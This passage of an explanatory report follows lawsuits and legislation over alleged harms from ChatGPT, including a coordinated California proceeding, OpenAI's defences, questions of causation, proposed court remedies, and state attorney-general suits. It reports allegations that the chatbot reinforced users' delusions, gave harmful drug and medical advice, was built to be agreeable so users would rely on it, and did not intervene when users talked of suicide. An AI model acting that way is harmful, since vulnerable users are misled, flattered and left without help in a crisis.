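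Irwin, Madden and Brooks are alive and sue for their own injuries, though the petition lists wrongful death among Irwin's and Madden's claims, apparently by mistake. The three have no suicide statute to cite, so they depend more on the design and warning claims. OpenAI can't argue that a suicide broke the causal chain in their cases, but they have to show that ChatGPT caused or worsened their delusions, and that they didn't just happen to fall ill while using it. Hill and Works have to show the same. TJL alleges that months of conversations with ChatGPT led to their psychosis, in Hill's case after she had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one.

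The plaintiffs in the medical-advice cases also claim that OpenAI practises medicine without a licence. Sam Nelson's parents allege that GPT-4o gave their son personalised advice about drugs, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT dismissed his dizziness and told him to rest in a recliner. He put off treatment for about six weeks, until a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. One of his doctors allegedly blamed the clot on his immobility, FindLaw reports.

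Winters's causal claim is therefore a familiar medical one, which experts can test against his records. But he also says he had symptoms of the clot throughout those six weeks. If the clot formed before he followed the advice, his case is about delayed treatment. His legal theory has a separate weakness because he blames false information for his injury, much as the mushroom-pickers did in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, and they lost.

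Winters also asked the court to halt Health in ChatGPT, a feature that connects the chatbot to users' medical records, until independent auditors had checked its safety. OpenAI launched it the next day. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reports that hundreds of physicians helped build the feature and that OpenAI warned in its announcement that ChatGPT can still get medical questions wrong.

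### One judge for all the cases

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition and placed twelve suits in a coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431. Coordination puts one judge in charge of preparing similar cases from different counties. An OpenAI engineer can testify once instead of in every suit, and the judge can decide a shared legal question once. TJL and SMVLC estimated that the first eight cases alone would need testimony from at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. The plaintiffs' suits remain separate and need not go to trial together.

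OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank is suing on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son killed her after consulting ChatGPT. The Raines' suit was the oldest, so they probably had the most to lose from a delay. Murphy's order halted all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, and it barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

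By December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a local report. There was still no reported trial date or ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

An appeal from such a ruling would go to California's First Appellate District. A published decision there would bind trial judges across the state, unlike Conway's ruling in *Garcia*. A related suit, brought for the son's estate, is continuing in federal court after OpenAI failed to stop it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The state decision would not bind a federal judge in the same way, so the two courts may reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

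### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's broadest argument is that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a software-based service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, gives the argument some support, noting that courts have typically viewed software as a service. Carrier's lawyers hedge by calling GPT-4o a "product and/or product-like software". If OpenAI won this point, the families would have to rely mainly on negligence, and the allegations about testing would become much more important.

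In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms barred people under 18 from using the chatbot without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

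OpenAI's argument from its terms of use looks weak. A manufacturer in California has to allow for foreseeable misuse, and teenagers will predictably ignore an age rule. OpenAI has a stronger argument if a user deliberately disguised a dangerous request. Its evidence that a user was already ill also matters, but it isn't a complete defence, because defendants are generally liable for worsening an already vulnerable person's condition.

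Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI also argued, in Florida litigation over a mass shooting, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That would be harder to argue about Alice Carrier, who allegedly wrote about suicide dozens of times on a system that scored each message. But Winters also accuses OpenAI of invading his privacy, as do plaintiffs in the October suits. A person can consistently object to a company exploiting intimate conversations and still want it to act in an emergency, but the lawyers will have to explain how closely OpenAI should monitor what people write.

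OpenAI also says it has improved ChatGPT. It published a post about helping people in crisis on the day the Raines sued, and it introduced parental controls a month later. In October 2025 it reported that, by its own measurements, work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. When Nelson's parents sued, a spokesperson told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*) that Nelson had used an earlier version that was no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

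These changes may also help the plaintiffs. California generally does not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent, but its courts allow such evidence in strict liability cases. Because strict liability applies to products, the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product also affects whether a jury would hear about the changes.

Mathias Habib's case will test OpenAI's reliance on its improvements to ChatGPT, because he died in April 2026, after most of them had been made. TJL says that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into bleak philosophical conversations, and told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. This allegation is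 difficult for the family because philosophy is about as clear an example of ideas and expression as a court could find. Their stronger claim is that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.

### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

The number of deaths among ChatGPT users is, by itself, very weak evidence that the product caused them. TJL and SMVLC cite OpenAI's figure of 700 million weekly users in August 2025. At the world average of roughly nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 60,000 of those users would die by suicide annually even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Each family has to show that ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in their relative's death.

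Carrier's lawyers cite a California statute that bars an AI developer from arguing that its system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still argue that something else caused the death.

Chat logs are the families' best evidence because they record what a person wrote and how ChatGPT replied. If Carrier's account is right, ChatGPT gave Alice good answers in 2024 and much worse ones in 2025, while her diagnosis stayed the same. That makes her illness a less satisfying explanation, although her relationships had also changed. No one can tell from the logs what she would have done without the chatbot.

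OpenAI's internal data could give the plaintiffs stronger evidence. The company released its April 2025 update on a known date and soon withdrew it, so experts could compare the replies that users in crisis received before, during and after that week. If OpenAI first tested the update on a random share of users, its records would amount to an experiment. Experts could also run a person's messages through different versions of the model to see whether a safer one was available. The families' cases would still differ. Adam Raine, for example, died about two weeks before the April update.

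Published research does not yet supply the missing evidence. Carrier's lawyers cite *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), by Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues. The study, conducted with seven peer counsellors and three licensed psychologists, identified 15 ethical risks in chatbots instructed to act as therapists, including displays of empathy that mislead the user. It supports the claim that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. But it did not follow users to find out whether the chatbots made them ill, so a jury can't use it to determine how often that happens or whether it happened to Alice.

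## What Jain argues about liability and regulation

Jain wants the lawsuits to change how companies build chatbots, and she also wants new laws. A verdict for one of these families would compensate them for past harm, but OpenAI could still leave ChatGPT much as it is. In a November 2025 statement from the Tech Justice Law Project, she said the time for OpenAI to regulate itself was over. She called for companies to face "a cost to launching products to market before ensuring they are safe".

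### Why she goes to court first

Jain turned to the courts after watching lobbyists defeat one bill after another, but she still supports legislation. In a 2025 interview for the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Expert Voices on Atrocity Prevention*, she called herself "a fan of duties of care and loyalty". A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable steps to avoid harming its users, and a duty of loyalty would stop it from putting its own interests ahead of theirs. Jain compared these duties to what a doctor owes a patient. She likes them because lawmakers wouldn't need to list every danger in advance.

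She thought the chance of either duty becoming law was slim. She also acknowledged that some litigators consider the duties redundant because companies already owe their customers a duty under existing law. The ruling in *Garcia* partly supports this view, since Judge Conway let the negligence claim proceed without any special duty.

Jain wants courts or legislatures to regulate a product's design rather than its individual outputs. Some months after Sewell Setzer's death, his mother phoned Jain to say that Character.AI now had chatbots imitating him. Jain tried one and found its voice "eerily similar", she told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The company could delete those characters, but unless it changed the system, users could make more.

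According to Tech Justice Law, Character.AI raised its minimum age from 13 to 18 in October 2025, after the group's first suit, investigations by state attorneys general and further cases. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but no court ordered it, and outsiders can't tell how much each of these pressures mattered.

### Immunity, and bots that pose as therapists

TJL's principle that harmful conduct should not escape the law just because software carried it out is the closest thing to a statement of Jain's position on immunity. That principle would rule out extending Section 230 to the output of a company's own model.

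Others think AI companies need that protection. Reason's *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* points to a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would remove the immunity for generative AI, and infers that the immunity already exists. The inference is weak, because legislators often write bills to settle an unclear point of law. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that Section 230 tends to protect an AI system that extracts quotations like a search engine, but that Congress didn't write it for material a platform generates itself.

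The best argument against immunity comes from the law professor Eugene Volokh, in a 2023 paper quoted in *Reason*. If somebody libels you on a forum, you can't sue the forum, but you can sue the person who wrote the post. If a chatbot libels you and its maker is immune, you have nobody to sue. The same would be true for a family whose child a chatbot had injured.

Tech Justice Law (TJL) says it urged the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in October 2026 to treat health chatbots, including bots that pose as therapists, as medical devices. The FDA requires makers of riskier devices to show that their products are safe and effective before selling them, so the burden of proof would shift to the company before anyone was hurt. But whether a product counts as a device depends largely on its maker's intended use, and a company could say that a pretend psychotherapist is entertainment. Jain's colleague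 Tiffany Gillis Brown argued on the podcast Margin of Thought with Priten that such disclaimers do not protect companies from liability. A court could agree with her, but that would not necessarily give the FDA power over the product.

### Changing a chatbot by court order

Jain and seven co-authors set out what courts could order besides damages in *Designing Technology Remedies*, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute in May 2026. Three of the co-authors also work at TJL. The group reviewed nearly 100 earlier orders and settlements and concluded from the tobacco, opioid and e-cigarette cases that money alone rarely changes the behavior of a company that can pay from its profits.

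They would restrict what a chatbot remembers about its users and ban the use of minors' data for targeted advertising. They would also stop companies from rewarding staff for results associated with harm, much as opioid settlements ended pay tied to sales volume. They would make the company fund a public archive of documents from the litigation, like the one researchers still use to study the tobacco industry. They do not recommend staff training or more consent pop-ups, which regulators have often demanded to little effect.

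They want minors to get, by default, a version of the chatbot without features that mimic a human being. If a court ordered OpenAI to provide one, the company would have to identify users under 18 and give them a version that did not, for instance, profess feelings or act like a friend. The co-authors rely on social media research showing that most people keep the default setting. If a teenager switched the human-like features back on, OpenAI would have to show an on-screen warning and regularly remind any parent with a linked account that safer settings were available.

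An independent monitor would check compliance for the court. The monitor could read internal records, interview employees and supervise audits timed to OpenAI's product updates. The company would also have to run a holdout experiment, exempting some users from design changes for at least 12 months and comparing them with everyone else. It would fund a separate survey of users by outside researchers but could not interfere with their work.

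A judge would struggle to define the features to remove. Alice Carrier's mother objects to phrases such as "I understand", but a tutor might use the same words about algebra, and OpenAI would need to know exactly what the order forbade. OpenAI would probably also argue that an order about a chatbot's manner restricts speech. It is also unclear how much the change would protect teenagers, since the co-authors support this remedy with a youth organisation's draft bill and not an experiment.

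If OpenAI kept some teenagers on the old version as a holdout for comparison, it would leave them with the design that the court had found dangerous. The court could instead move every minor to the new version first and exempt a group only from later updates, but then the experiment would not show whether the original order had worked.

Jain and her co-authors warn that a company may follow an order's wording while avoiding its purpose. They also write that companies are cutting their internal research on harm because plaintiffs use it as evidence. They therefore propose orders that require companies to keep measuring harm. They concede that such orders need years of supervision and work better for attorneys general and regulators than for private plaintiffs, which limits what TJL can achieve with its own lawsuits.

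### From Garcia's testimony to legislation

TJL's clients made the case for liability to Congress on 16 September 2025. The first request in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025) was for senators to protect state product liability and consumer protection law. Garcia also asked them to ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot conversations with children and to require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols. One of the characters Sewell talked to had claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She also wanted parents to have access to their children's data. Her lawyers had read Sewell's final messages, but she had not been allowed to, because Character Technologies called them trade secrets.

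Hawley and Dick Durbin, the senators who led the hearing, introduced the AI LEAD Act about two weeks later. It would classify AI systems as products, which would settle for federal claims the question Conway had to address in *Garcia*. Individuals, groups of plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue in federal court, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says plaintiffs would have four years to sue, and a company could not presume a danger was obvious to anyone under 18.

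Jain endorsed the bill in a statement from the Tech Justice Law Project (2025). She argued that strong product liability law makes companies think about safety throughout development, "not only when products fail and things go wrong". This is the usual economic argument for liability, and it assumes that companies expect to lose in court. Until a plaintiff wins at trial, companies can only guess how much a dangerous design will cost them.

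Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, lists the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as its latest action. A second bill, the GUARD Act, would limit companies' ability to offer companion chatbots to minors. In April 2026, when the committee was about to consider that bill, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) joined more than 60 organisations in supporting it. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

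California moved faster with SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. A person injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. A family can therefore sue over a specific violation without having to persuade a jury that the whole design was defective, though they still have to connect the violation to the injury. The law came too late for most of TJL's clients, who were injured in 2025 or earlier.

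Jain seems to want a federal minimum that states can exceed. The AI LEAD Act would override conflicting state laws but let states adopt stronger protections, according to the bill tracker LegisTrack. In October 2025 she also took the argument to a Georgia Senate committee, testifying with Garcia and her TJL colleague Melodi Dinçer. The following month, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

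### When states sue

Attorneys general have also begun suing under existing state laws. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. It relies on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, calls ChatGPT a public nuisance and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to News From The States. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, and Texas filed suit on 23 October. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the eight states' argument as one about trust. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would rely on it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks.

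These suits avoid the hardest part of TJL's cases, proving that the chatbot caused an injury. A state that alleges deception generally has to prove that OpenAI made safety claims likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It usually doesn't have to show that any particular person believed them or was hurt. The standard of proof in both kinds of case is normally "more likely than not". Florida's nuisance claim is harder to prove than a deception claim because it requires harm to the public at large.

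Damages go to the injured person or their family, while civil penalties go to the state. Penalties can be much larger because a state can count violations across its whole population. In 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the state's case over misleading consumers and endangering children. A California jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a single plaintiff who blamed them for her addiction to social media. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta later agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

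States can also seek changes to the product. The Week's *Florida sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT harms kids* reports that Florida wants more protection for children's data and stronger parental controls. The state also wants OpenAI to stop describing ChatGPT as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC. A deception claim alone may not change the design, since a company can stop making misleading statements without altering its product. For that, the states would need their unfairness or nuisance claims, or a negotiated settlement. TJL issued a statement supporting the eight states, which is consistent with Jain's view that attorneys general are better placed to supervise a long court order.

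### The case against liability

OpenAI told the eight states that it would work with them on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It has a point, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, and a teenager who disliked a more restrained ChatGPT could switch to another chatbot. Jain answers that the industry defeats general rules or challenges them in court, so families can't wait for them. She also supports a federal bill that would cover every developer. She and OpenAI therefore disagree mostly about what should happen until such a law passes, and whether the law should let injured people sue.

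Jain faces a harder objection about companies that supply models to others. Eric Goldman warned after *Garcia* that strict liability could lead developers to keep their models to themselves. The AI LEAD Act would add to that concern because it would make both developers and the companies that deploy their models liable. Legaltech News' *Onerous Bill Offers Early Sign That AI Developers Will Face Massive Litigation* (2026) warns of heavy litigation risks for developers. Barnes & Thornburg object that the bill would cover any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier conduct. A company cannot redesign a product it has already sold, so this part of the bill would compensate people without making those products safer.

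Jain said the bill would promote "responsible development and innovation", but she does not appear to have answered the point about licensing. One possible answer is to limit suppliers' liability with the component-part test that Conway applied to Google. Small developers would still have to predict what a jury might call a defect in a general-purpose model.

Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* questions Jain's focus on design, noting that courts have dismissed many suits over addictive social media features because the complaints were really about content. Jain and her co-authors reply that courts now let more of these cases proceed, and the verdicts against Meta support them. But Section 230 was a major obstacle in those cases, while for chatbots the free speech objection is more serious.

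Jain and her co-authors answer the objection to age checks more fully than any other. Any rule that treats minors differently requires a company to estimate everyone's age, so adults may have to hand over a face scan or an identity document, and some will be wrongly refused. Jain and her co-authors accept these drawbacks. They would make companies offer several ways to prove age, collect as little data as possible and delete it after the check. They would also count both the adults a system wrongly blocks and the children it lets through. Facial estimates are unreliable near an age limit and can be less accurate for some racial groups, and Jain and her co-authors expect some minors to get around any system, so they want other protections as well.
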